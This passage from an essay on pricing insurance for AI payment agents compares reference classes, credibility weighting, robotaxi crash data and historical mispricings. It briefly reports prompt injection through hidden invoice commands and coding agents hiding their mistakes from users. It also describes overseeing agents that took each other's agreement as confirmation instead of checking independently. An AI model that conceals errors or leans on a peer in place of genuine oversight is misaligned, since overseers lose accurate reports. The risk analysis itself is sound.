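| Defective products | High once engineers find the defect | Seldom | Weeks to years | Recalls stop further harm only | One batch or design |
| Automated vehicles | Varies with roads and software | Seldom | Seconds | Good for cars, poor for injuries | All cars on one release |

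No row matches the agent in every column. Trout and colleagues also argue that agents differ from three of the classes. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, which doesn't work on a firewall, and a single update can change many agents at once, which can't happen with employees. Conventional business software is mostly deterministic and built for a bounded purpose, while agents accept open-ended requests. The researchers add that agents have been known to take on a new persona after a catastrophic mistake, which human professionals typically don't do.

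For ordinary errors, the company's invoice clerks are probably the best comparison. They processed the same suppliers' invoices under the same approval rules, and the company can count their mistakes per payment. Their record is much less useful for the worst case, because a clerk works slowly enough for a colleague to intervene.

Cyber incidents are a better guide to deliberate attacks. In a forged-invoice fraud, the attacker has reason to put more effort into deceiving an agent with access to $2 million than one with access to $2,000. But Xu and colleagues describe cyber insurance as a field with correlated exposure and sparse incident data, so a rate borrowed from it is rather uncertain. The comparison may be more useful for other questions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), for example, uses the history of cyber cover to understand how insurers are rewording their policies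 for AI.

Software and product defects are most useful for thinking about shared failure. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world at the same time, and Trout and colleagues put the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. An insurer can use that event to imagine a bad model update, although that event was an outage and the payments agent could also send money to the wrong people. Product recalls are similar, though slower, because one design flaw can affect every unit a factory has sold.

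Automated vehicles share more of the agent's features than the other classes do. Software makes the decisions, its behaviour depends on the setting, and an update can change every vehicle in the fleet. However, few people try to make cars crash, and nobody can infer a rate of wrongful payments from a rate of collisions. Vehicles do offer a worked example of the statistical problem, with far better data than is available for agents.

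### Turning several classes into a margin

Because each class fits only part of the problem, the company should use several and keep frequency separate from severity. Suppose its auditors found 60 wrongful payments among the last 300,000 that clerks made, or 2 per 10,000. A vendor of conventional payment software reports 0.5 per 10,000, and a survey of companies that tried early AI agents reports 10. All these figures are invented. Applied to 200,000 payments averaging $400, they give very different yearly costs:

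| Reference class | Wrongful payments per 10,000 | Per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 0.5 | 10 | $4,000 |
| The company's clerks | 2 | 40 | $16,000 |
| Early AI agents | 10 | 200 | $80,000 |

The next step is to write down how the agent differs from each class and whether each difference raises or lowers the estimate. The agent doesn't get tired, which should make it err less often than the clerks. It can obey a command hidden in an invoice, which should make it err more often, and it can repeat a mistake across a supplier's whole backlog, which raises the cost. Flyvbjerg allows planners to add less to their estimates than the class suggests only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their peers did. Under an equivalent rule, the company could assume a lower error rate than the clerks' only if it had evidence from the agent itself.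 Recording the differences before anyone sees the final figure also makes it harder to choose a class to get a preferred answer.

The margin should be wider when the classes have different loss rates. The average of the three rates is about 4.2 per 10,000, or $33,000 a year. That is a defensible expected cost if the company has no reason to trust one class more than another. But a reserve of $33,000 would fall far short if the early agents are the right comparison. A company that reserves $80,000 because it doesn't know which class is right ties up an extra $47,000.

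The same exercise suggests that better information would be worth most for large frauds. Suppose a forger would empty the account once in 100 years according to one reference class and once in 10 according to another. The expected cost is then either $20,000 or $200,000 a year. This $180,000 gap is more than twice the $76,000 gap for ordinary errors, so the company should worry more about which record of fraud applies to the agent than about whether the agent is more accurate than a clerk. It could also make the choice of record matter less by lowering the amount that one forged invoice can obtain.

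### How much weight a deployment's own record deserves

Once the agent is running, it starts to produce a record of its own, and the company has to decide how far to trust that record over the reference class. Actuaries have a standard tool for this, called credibility theory. The estimate is a weighted average:

*estimate = Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × (class rate)*

*Z* is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, gives its usual form as

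*Z = n ÷ (n + k)*

where *n* is the amount of exposure in the case's own record and *k* is the variance within a single risk divided by the variance between risks. Within-risk variance is the luck in one deployment's results. Between-risk variance measures how much deployments really differ from one another. If results are mostly luck, *k* is large and the estimate stays close to the class. If deployments differ greatly, *k* is small and the agent's own record soon dominates. At *n* = *k* the two count equally.

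Suppose the class rate is the clerks' rate of 2 wrongful payments per 10,000, and the true rates of different deployments have a standard deviation of 2 per 10,000. For rare, independent errors, the variance per payment is roughly equal to the rate, so *k* = 0.0002 ÷ 0.0002² = 5,000 payments. In its first month the agent makes 15,000 live payments, of which 6 are wrongful, or 4 per 10,000. Then *Z* = 15,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.75, and the estimate is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 per 10,000, or 70 wrongful payments a year. The 3,000 simulated payments would have had a weight of only 0.375, even if each were as informative as a live one.

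The estimate depends on *k*, which depends on the standard deviation between deployments, and nobody has measured that for AI agents. If it were half as large as assumed, *k* would be 20,000, the weight would fall to 0.43, and the estimate would be about 57 a year. Motor insurers can calculate this spread from thousands of policies. An insurer of payment agents would need records from many separate deployments to do the same, so for now it has to guess.

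Credibility weighting also shows why the choice of class matters most for the rarest losses. Suppose that, based on one class, a fraud is expected once in 100 years, or once in 20 million payments. With the same assumption about spread, *k* is 20 million, so a full year without such a fraud gets a weight of about 1%. The other 99% of the estimate still comes from the class.

### A test on robotaxis

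In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tries to apply experience with robotaxis in known settings to a new one, as an insurer of agents would have to do with agents. The study uses 648 crashes that Waymo, a robotaxi company, reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, all with the automated system verified as engaged. The regulator's file doesn't include mileage, so Jang used Waymo's published totals to estimate it at about 116 million miles across four cities.

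| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | | |

The weights imply a *k* of about 56 million miles, more than any of these cities had. Austin had the highest crash rate, but its record gets so little weight that its blended rate is the same as those of San Francisco and Los Angeles. Austin's record may deserve more weight. If crashes occurred independently at a constant rate, Austin would be very unlikely to have 74 of them by chance with a true rate of 6.1. Jang estimated how much chance affected each city's results from the differences between software versions and quarters, so any real change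 over time counted as noise and lowered the weights.

The study's more elaborate model assumes that crash counts vary only by chance after accounting for road conditions, city and software version. With that model's estimate of the spread between cities, Jang's simplified formula would give Austin's 74 crashes a weight of about 0.9. Two reasonable methods therefore give Austin's own record very different weights, an eighth in one case and about nine-tenths in the other.

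Jang then used the elaborate model to forecast crash rates in Miami, Boston and Denver before counting any local experience. Ordinary credibility theory would give every new city the same average. Jang wanted each forecast to rely most on data from similar cities, so Jang trained a small neural network to measure similarity, using 5,239 map cells from seven cities. The network used features such as road layout, population density and past fatal crashes, and learned to rate cells as similar when human drivers crashed at similar rates in them. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scored 0.87 and Miami 0.80 with San Francisco, and Denver scored 0.76 with Austin.

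| New city | Closest existing city | Median forecast (crashes per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

The intervals are very wide. The top of Miami's is about 250 times the bottom, and even Denver's top is 19 times its bottom. More strangely, the medians are only about 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, while the four existing cities averaged 5.6 and the safest of them had 2.9. Denver's whole interval lies below 4, although its closest match, Austin, had 10.2.

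The software version appears to explain the gap. Jang's model multiplies a baseline rate by separate effects for road conditions, city and software version, but the formula for a new city omits the version effect. One version accounts for about 99% of the crash records, and its estimated effect of 1.81 on a logarithmic scale multiplies the crash rate by about six (e^1.81 ≈ 6.1). Including that factor would raise the medians to about 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver, in line with the existing cities. Jang doesn't discuss the discrepancy, so this explanation is an inference.

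Forecasts that leave out the version effect describe a hypothetical version of typical risk, not the one involved in nearly all the crashes. An insurer that relied on them would expect only a fifth to an eighth as many crashes as Waymo's cars have been having. The sixfold effect may not reflect a real difference in safety. Waymo's mileage totals are by city, not by version, and if the model assigned the rarer versions more miles than they drove, it would understate their risk and overstate the common version's.

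Local experience would correct the forecasts fairly quickly. Jang calculates that Miami's median forecast would fall to 0.30 if the first million miles there had no crashes and rise to 2.13 if they had three. At the average rate of the four existing cities, a million miles would bring five or six crashes.

**Whether similarity helps.** Jang tested whether the learned similarity measure improved predictions by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Applying one pooled rate to every city gave a total score of −133, where higher is better. Letting cities differ greatly improved the score, to −28. Adding the learned similarity gave −30, and the ranking of the methods that let cities differ changed from run to run, so there is no evidence yet that measuring how cities differ improves predictions further.

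Jang also ran simulations to see how much data it would take to detect an advantage for the learned measure. With about twelve cities, a single test would favour it over a simpler measure 80% of the time. The simulations assumed that the learned measure was correct, so they are not evidence that the advantage exists. For AI agents, the equivalent of a city is a separate deployment, and an insurer would need comparable records from perhaps a dozen or more deployments to tell whether its way of judging similarity worked.

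Jang's figures count every reportable crash, regardless of fault. Jang also cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million, which is less than a tenth of the crash rate. An insurer that priced liability cover from the crash rate would charge far too much. The payments company could make the same mistake if it counted every keying error by its clerks but counted only the agent's payments that a supplier disputed.

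The company also has to log which version of the model made each payment. When the vendor replaces the model, the old version's payments should get a lower credibility weight than the new version's own, because the old version is a closely related but different agent.

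## When older product categories gave the wrong answer

A track record borrowed from an older product category can work for years and then fail because of a difference that somebody could have found beforehand. This happened to insurers with ransomware, to NASA with the Space Shuttle, and to the sponsors of a drug trial in London. Companies that treat AI agents like chatbots may be making the same mistake. Early nuclear insurance is the usual counterexample, but the evidence for it is weaker than the people who cite it suggest.

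### Data-breach policies and ransomware

Cyber insurance began largely as cover for data breaches. A company that lost its customers' records had to notify them, hire lawyers and perhaps settle a lawsuit, and the bill grew with the number of records. Insurers could price a policy from the applicant's industry, revenue and record count. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, so the loss depends mainly on how long the victim can't operate. A factory with little customer data can have a larger claim than a shop with millions of records.

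Insurers track such changes through the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives 40% to 60% as the usual target and 32.4% as the ratio for the US cyber market in 2017. Figures collected by US state regulators show about 35% in 2018, 45% in 2019, and roughly 67% in both 2020 and 2021. Insurers then raised prices. According to the broker Marsh, US cyber prices in the last quarter of 2021 were on average 130% higher than a year earlier. Many insurers also cut their limits and turned away applicants that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. By 2022 the loss ratio had fallen to around 45%.

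A market average of 67% doesn't bankrupt an insurer, and one-year policies let insurers correct their prices quickly. Policyholders paid for much of the mistake through higher premiums, and some could no longer afford cover.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the jump in the loss ratio as a side effect of the pandemic, when staff working from home gave attackers new openings. Trout and colleagues put more of the blame on insurers, who competed for customers instead of insisting on basic security. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because the loss ratio had already risen by about ten points in 2019. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that the average ransom payment in its cases rose from about $13,000 in early 2019 to $84,000 by the end of that year. The gangs had learned to pick larger victims and charge them more. An insurer that sorted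 its claims by cause could have seen this change before the pandemic began.

The low loss ratio of 2017 was also less reassuring than it looked, because cyber insurers' figures left out most of the largest cyber loss to date. The NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion, but much of that money came from property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. The drug maker Merck alone fought its property insurers over $1.4 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes the stable ratio as a sign that insurers had priced such events in, but the ratio didn't include those property claims.

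### The Space Shuttle's safety factor of three

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures in his appendix to the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the loss of Challenger. The Shuttle had broken up on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven astronauts aboard. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

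Earlier rocket flights were a usable reference class for the Shuttle. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for mature rockets and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that this record didn't apply to crewed flights, which received more care and had succeeded far more often. But there had been only about 30 American crewed flights before the Shuttle, all on liquid-fuel rockets, and the Shuttle was the first crewed vehicle to rely on large solid-fuel boosters.

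The managers also borrowed the engineering term "safety factor". Hot gas had been eroding the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. In tests, a ring failed only when a cut went about three times as deep as the erosion, so managers spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the designers never meant the beam to crack. A safety factor makes sense when engineers understand how load causes damage, and nobody at NASA knew what controlled the depth of the erosion. Challenger's launch was about 15°F colder than any before it, and the cold stiffened the rings, which failed to seal a joint.

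Technicians had been finding eroded rings on recovered boosters for years before the accident, so there had been a warning. The 24 successful flights before it were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of loss on each flight, there is a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about 1 in 68 flights. The second loss, Columbia in 2003, followed years of foam strikes that managers had also come to accept because earlier flights had survived them. NASA later estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers had probably been optimistic about the early years.

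### A safe dose for monkeys

In March 2006, doctors at a research unit in London gave six healthy volunteers a new antibody, TGN1412, intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. After the standard adjustment for body size, the dose was still 160 times lower than the monkeys', while the default safety factor in US guidance at the time was only ten. All six men became critically ill within a day as their immune systems attacked their own organs. They survived, though one lost fingers and toes.

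The factor of ten came from experience with conventional drugs, which tend to harm animals and people in similar ways but at somewhat different doses. Dividing the animal dose by ten allows for people being more sensitive. TGN1412 worked by activating T cells, a kind of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Researchers later found that the T cells responsible for the reaction in people had equivalents in the monkeys that lacked this receptor. The animal tests therefore missed the reaction, and dividing their result by any number could not be relied on to give a safe human dose.

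A British government expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff calculated that the starting dose would have occupied about 90% of the receptors in a volunteer's body. The sponsor could have done the same calculation before the trial. Staff dosed the men only ten minutes apart, but symptoms began about an hour after each infusion, so waiting a few hours after the first man would have spared the other five.

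European regulators issued new guidance in 2007, telling researchers to base the starting dose of a high-risk drug on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, instead of the largest amount that seems harmless in animals, and to leave time between dosing one volunteer and the next. A later trial of the same antibody started at a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers tolerated it.

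### Wrong answers and wrong actions

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

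The old legal category worked well here. The tribunal treated the reply as a negligent misstatement, as it would have treated an error on an ordinary web page. Moffatt had to read the answer, rely on it and file a claim, which the airline's staff reviewed before any money was paid. The usual controls for chatbots, such as disclaimers, links to official policies and checks on sample conversations, are designed for cases where a person reads the output before it has any effect.

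If the airline had let the same system issue refunds, the system could have applied its invented rule to every bereaved customer who asked, with no claim for anyone to examine. Paying 2,000 customers C$650 each before an accountant noticed would have cost the airline C$1.3 million. The same error cost it C$812 when the system only gave a wrong answer. The error rate could be the same in both cases. A company should notice this difference when it gives the system a tool that can move money.

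Insurance wording has a similar gap. Many cyber policies cover break-ins, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier is using access that the company gave it. Professional liability policies for software firms generally pay when a customer suffers a loss from faulty work, but here the company has harmed itself. Trout and colleagues argue that agents fit neither category, because open-ended requests, prompt injection and simultaneous updates set them apart from ordinary software and employees. They also see a problem with intent, since coding agents have hidden their mistakes from users and it is unclear whether exclusions apply when an agent deceives people or causes harm against its developer's wishes.

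Each of their distinctions can be challenged, since clerks also fall for forged emails and the CrowdStrike update made conventional software fail in many places at once. The researchers have no claims data to show that the combination changes the cost of losses enough to need a new category. A badly drawn category can also cause disputes. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, warns that under a broad AI exclusion an insurer could contest a claim just because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause.

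### How well nuclear insurers really priced

Documents from the time support a more modest conclusion about the accuracy of early nuclear pricing than the one Trout and colleagues draw. Trout and colleagues call the pricing remarkably accurate because insurers estimated one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated one in 20,000.

The first nuclear insurers did not claim to know the odds of a major reactor accident. Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* described the new liability pools in 1959, when they had suffered no losses. Some experts refused to put a number on the chance of such an accident, and others gave estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year. Property damage estimates ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion. Butler saw most of the business as an extension of ordinary liability insurance, with a few new features such as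 the potential for catastrophe and injuries that might take years to appear. The insurers dealt with the uncertainty by pooling $60 million from more than 200 companies and refusing to cover anything above that.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, says that nuclear insurers modelled the causes of accidents because they had too few claims to study. In property insurance, this involved much guesswork. McClure reports in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* that by the end of 1971 the property pools had earned about $47 million in premiums and lost nearly $15 million. One accident could have cost them $100 million. The actuaries had no data on large nuclear losses, so they used the pattern of large fire losses. On that pattern, less than half of the money for claims would go towards losses above $5 million. Engineers and underwriters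 objected that radioactive contamination made catastrophes more likely than in a fire, and the actuaries settled on half.

They were just as cautious about their own good record. For large losses, they gave it a credibility weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*), where *n* was premiums, used as a measure of exposure, and *k* was $500 million. Thirteen profitable years received a weight of only about 10%. The overall rate cut for 1972 was 7.7%. If the NASA managers had treated 24 successful flights the same way, the flights would hardly have changed their estimate.

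The caution on price may not have lasted. In *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance*, Deitchman and King (1976) reported significantly lower rates and large refunds for nuclear operators, and credited both to the industry's excellent safety record. Three years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

Premiums set before the Three Mile Island accident provide the best check of the insurers' foresight. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, noted that insurers charged $1,000 for each million dollars of cover in the top layer of a reactor's liability policy. After expenses, $580 remained for claims, which implies odds of about 1 in 1,700. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* applies the same method to an accident that leads to $25 million in damage claims, as Three Mile Island did, and gets odds of about 1 in 1,060.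 The government's study implied odds of 1 in 33,000 for an accident of that cost. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years when the accident happened.

If one accident is enough to judge by, the insurers were therefore too optimistic by a factor of about two and the government by a factor of about 66. But one event in 500 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000. Three Mile Island is strong evidence against the government's figure, but it is little help in judging whether the insurers were right to within a factor of two or a factor of ten.

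Wood also doubts that premiums reflect what insurers believed. The price per million dollars stayed the same from $40 million of cover up to $95 million, although everyone thought larger accidents were less likely. The manager of the insurance pools explained that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. The estimate of 1 in 1,700 for that layer may therefore reflect little more than a minimum charge.

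A further weakness of the 1 in 400 figure is that it comes from premiums insurers set after Three Mile Island. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes it from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, in which Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) derived it from 1981 premiums. The property premiums, less expenses, came to between 1/571 and 1/327 of a maximum loss each year, close to the one accident in 517 reactor-years that Chernick and colleagues counted. Insurers who had just paid for Three Mile Island would be expected to charge about that much, so the match is no evidence that they could foresee the risk.

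The retrospective study that is supposed to have vindicated the insurers is a memo to the chairman of the US nuclear regulator, and it doesn't discuss insurers' estimates. In the memo, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, Taylor (1992) reports that the danger had fallen since the 1970s but warns that the absolute rates are very uncertain. A study circulated ten years earlier by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) would support the insurers, since it put severe core damage at about 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. But according to a letter held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983), the industry replied that this was thirty times too high, partly because the study ignored improvements made since the accident.

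Severity was harder to judge than frequency. McClure estimated that a complete meltdown would cost about $30 million if no radioactivity escaped the reactor vessel, and far more if it did. Chernick and colleagues treat Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown, as a $300 million property loss, the full policy limit. That loss accounted for about three-quarters of the property pool's losses up to 1980. The insurers survived because they had capped each policy and shared it widely. They would have needed those caps even if they had estimated the odds of an accident perfectly.

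*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues more broadly that insurers price the dangers they have thought of fairly well and fail with those they haven't. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and got through COVID-19 reasonably well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. The distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, since cyber insurers had heard of ransomware by 2019 and were still unprepared for it.

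### Warning signs in a borrowed record

The payments company could look for four signs of trouble before it relies on its clerks' record. It might first ask whether that record could contain the failure it fears. None of the clerks' 300,000 payments went astray because of a command hidden in an invoice, but a clerk would ignore such a command or never see it. That zero is therefore no more reassuring than the health of monkeys whose cells lacked the receptor. For a new failure mechanism, the company needs to test the agent itself.

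When adversaries adapt, a rate that was accurate last year can be wrong by the next renewal. Ransom payments rose more than sixfold during 2019, while the market's loss ratio rose by less than a third. A forger who finds wording that fools one agent can send it to every company using the same model, and ask for more money each time. The company should therefore count attempted frauds as well as successful ones, and record how much each forger asks for.

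Controls that work well among people can be weaker among AI agents, because agents may share the same flaws. Many firms have a second clerk approve large payments, and a company might give that job to a second agent. If each agent misses one forged invoice in 20 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one in 400. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, both could miss one in 20. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. The agents then took each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

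The last sign is a safety factor that people have copied without the reason for it. Suppose the company has always required a second signature on payments above $10,000. The rule worked partly because a clerk handles about 80 invoices a day. A clerk would need about 200 payments just under the threshold to empty the $2 million account, which would take two and a half days, and a colleague would probably notice. An agent could send all 200 in minutes, so the same rule gives far less protection.

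These signs come from cases chosen because they went wrong, and nobody has counted how often a loss record borrowed from an older category worked despite them. Nuclear power had a new failure mechanism, radioactive contamination, but its insurers still borrowed usefully from fire losses. They wrote down why a reactor differs from a burning warehouse, set aside more money for that reason, and did not reduce the extra amount after a few good years.

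## Estimating how often failures will happen

Besides the records of clerks and reactors, the company can use the payments agent's own short record. The agent made 3,000 simulated payments, and none was wrongful. Dividing zero by 3,000 gives a failure rate of zero, which can't be right for a system that reads invoices from strangers. The company can instead estimate the highest failure rate at which 3,000 payments without a failure would not be surprising.

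### The rule of three

Suppose each payment goes wrong with the same probability *p*, whatever happened to the others. One payment is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* payments in a row are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

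*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. On 200,000 payments a year, that allows up to 200 wrongful payments, which would cost $80,000 at the average of $400. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 307 wrongful payments a year. If one of the 3,000 trials had failed, the 95% bound would have been about 316 a year.

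The clean test of 3,000 payments is weak evidence that the agent is better than the clerks, because clerks who make 2 errors per 10,000 payments would also process 3,000 without an error 55% of the time. The test barely rules out the rate of 10 per 10,000 in the invented survey of early agents.

To show that the agent makes fewer than 10 wrongful payments a year, or one in 20,000, the company would need 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 trials without an error. An agent with half that rate, five a year, would have only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test could allow for one error, since about 95,000 trials with one error support the same claim.

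### Priors and the average rate

The 95% describes how often a test would come out clean at a given failure rate. People often misread it as the chance that the true rate is below the bound. To say how likely each rate is, or to find the average rate needed to set a price, someone has to state how plausible each rate was before the test, which statisticians call a prior.

A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* trials with no failure, it gives an expected failure rate of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or about 67 wrongful payments a year. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 100%. He designed it to give the same answer whether someone works in probabilities or, for example, odds. After the same trials, it gives an expected rate of 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1), or about 33 wrongful payments a year.

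The company could also start from its clerks' record. A prior with a mean of 2 failures per 10,000 payments and an equal standard deviation is equivalent to having already seen one failure in 5,000 payments. Adding the 3,000 trials without a failure gives an estimate of one in 8,000, as would credibility weighting.

| Prior | Average per year | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67 | 200 |
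| Jeffreys | 33 | 128 |
| Clerks' record | 25 | 75 |

The uniform prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs, since it gives a 50% chance that the agent gets more than half its payments wrong, but it is the most cautious of the three here. The choice of prior would hardly matter if there were many failures to count. With 60 failures in 300,000 payments, the averages from the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by less than 1%. With no failures in 3,000 payments, they differ by a factor of two, so an insurer who quotes an average should also state the prior.

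### Limits on proving reliability by testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing whether an aircraft meets that limit would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

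NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. They also examined some apparent shortcuts. Reliability growth models project how the failure rate will fall as programmers fix faults, but they still need too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side helps only to the extent that they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found that assumption hard to justify.

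Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest". In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is about even. Under the uniform prior, the payments agent has a 50% chance of making another 3,000 payments without a failure and a 1.5% chance of going a year without one.

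Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. Crashes on American roads were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

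The 116 million miles in Jang's robotaxi study were plenty for measuring crashes, but less than half of what Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires. Similarly, the payments company can test for ordinary errors in a few months, but to show that a fraud that empties the account happens no more than once in 100 years, it would need 60 million payments without one, or 300 years of business.

### Getting more from each test

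Until claims data exist, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails in the conditions it will face. A good evaluation produces something like an actuarial table, with a frequency for each type of failure. It also measures the current version of one system, whereas claims data describe older versions of many systems. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluations frequently, perhaps every quarter.

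The harder step is estimating losses from test failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluation results cannot measure risk by themselves, and that small changes in prompts or set-up can change them considerably. An agent that files an invoice under the wrong heading has failed the test but lost nobody any money. The payments company should count the failures that would have sent money to the wrong place and record the others separately.

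The company can also focus its tests on the cases it thinks are most likely to fail. Suppose one invoice in 100 gives new bank details for a known supplier, and the company suspects that these invoices cause most errors. A random set of 3,000 invoices would include only about 30 of them. If the company instead runs 3,000 tests on such invoices alone and finds six errors, the agent gets 0.2% of them wrong. About 2,000 will arrive in a year, so the company should expect four such wrongful payments. A random test of the same size would probably have found none of these errors. However, the result covers only the kind of invoice the company already suspected.

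**Near misses**, events that almost became failures, are more common than failures, so they provide more data. Suppose none of the 3,000 simulated payments went to the wrong supplier, but the logs show 12 cases in which the agent chose the wrong supplier and a later check stopped the payment. That is an error rate of 0.4%, or 800 errors a year. To measure how many errors the check misses, the company plants 500 deliberate ones, and the check misses 10, or 2%. The estimate is 800 × 2% = 16 wrongful payments a year.

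The 2% is the weak point because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and an automated check may miss the same mistakes the agent misses. Staff also have to treat a near miss as a warning, which the Shuttle's managers failed to do.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst scores

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single good answer doesn't show that it always answers well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them after 10,000 tries at each. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

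These small probabilities provide information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used them to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They measured the probability *p* that each test query would produce the bad behaviour and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotting each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. They extended the line to forecast the score of the worst query in a larger set.

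If the highest failure probability among the queries is written as 1 in 10^k, the forecast in effect assumes that k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of failing and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so its next two values are about 2.67 and 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would then fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

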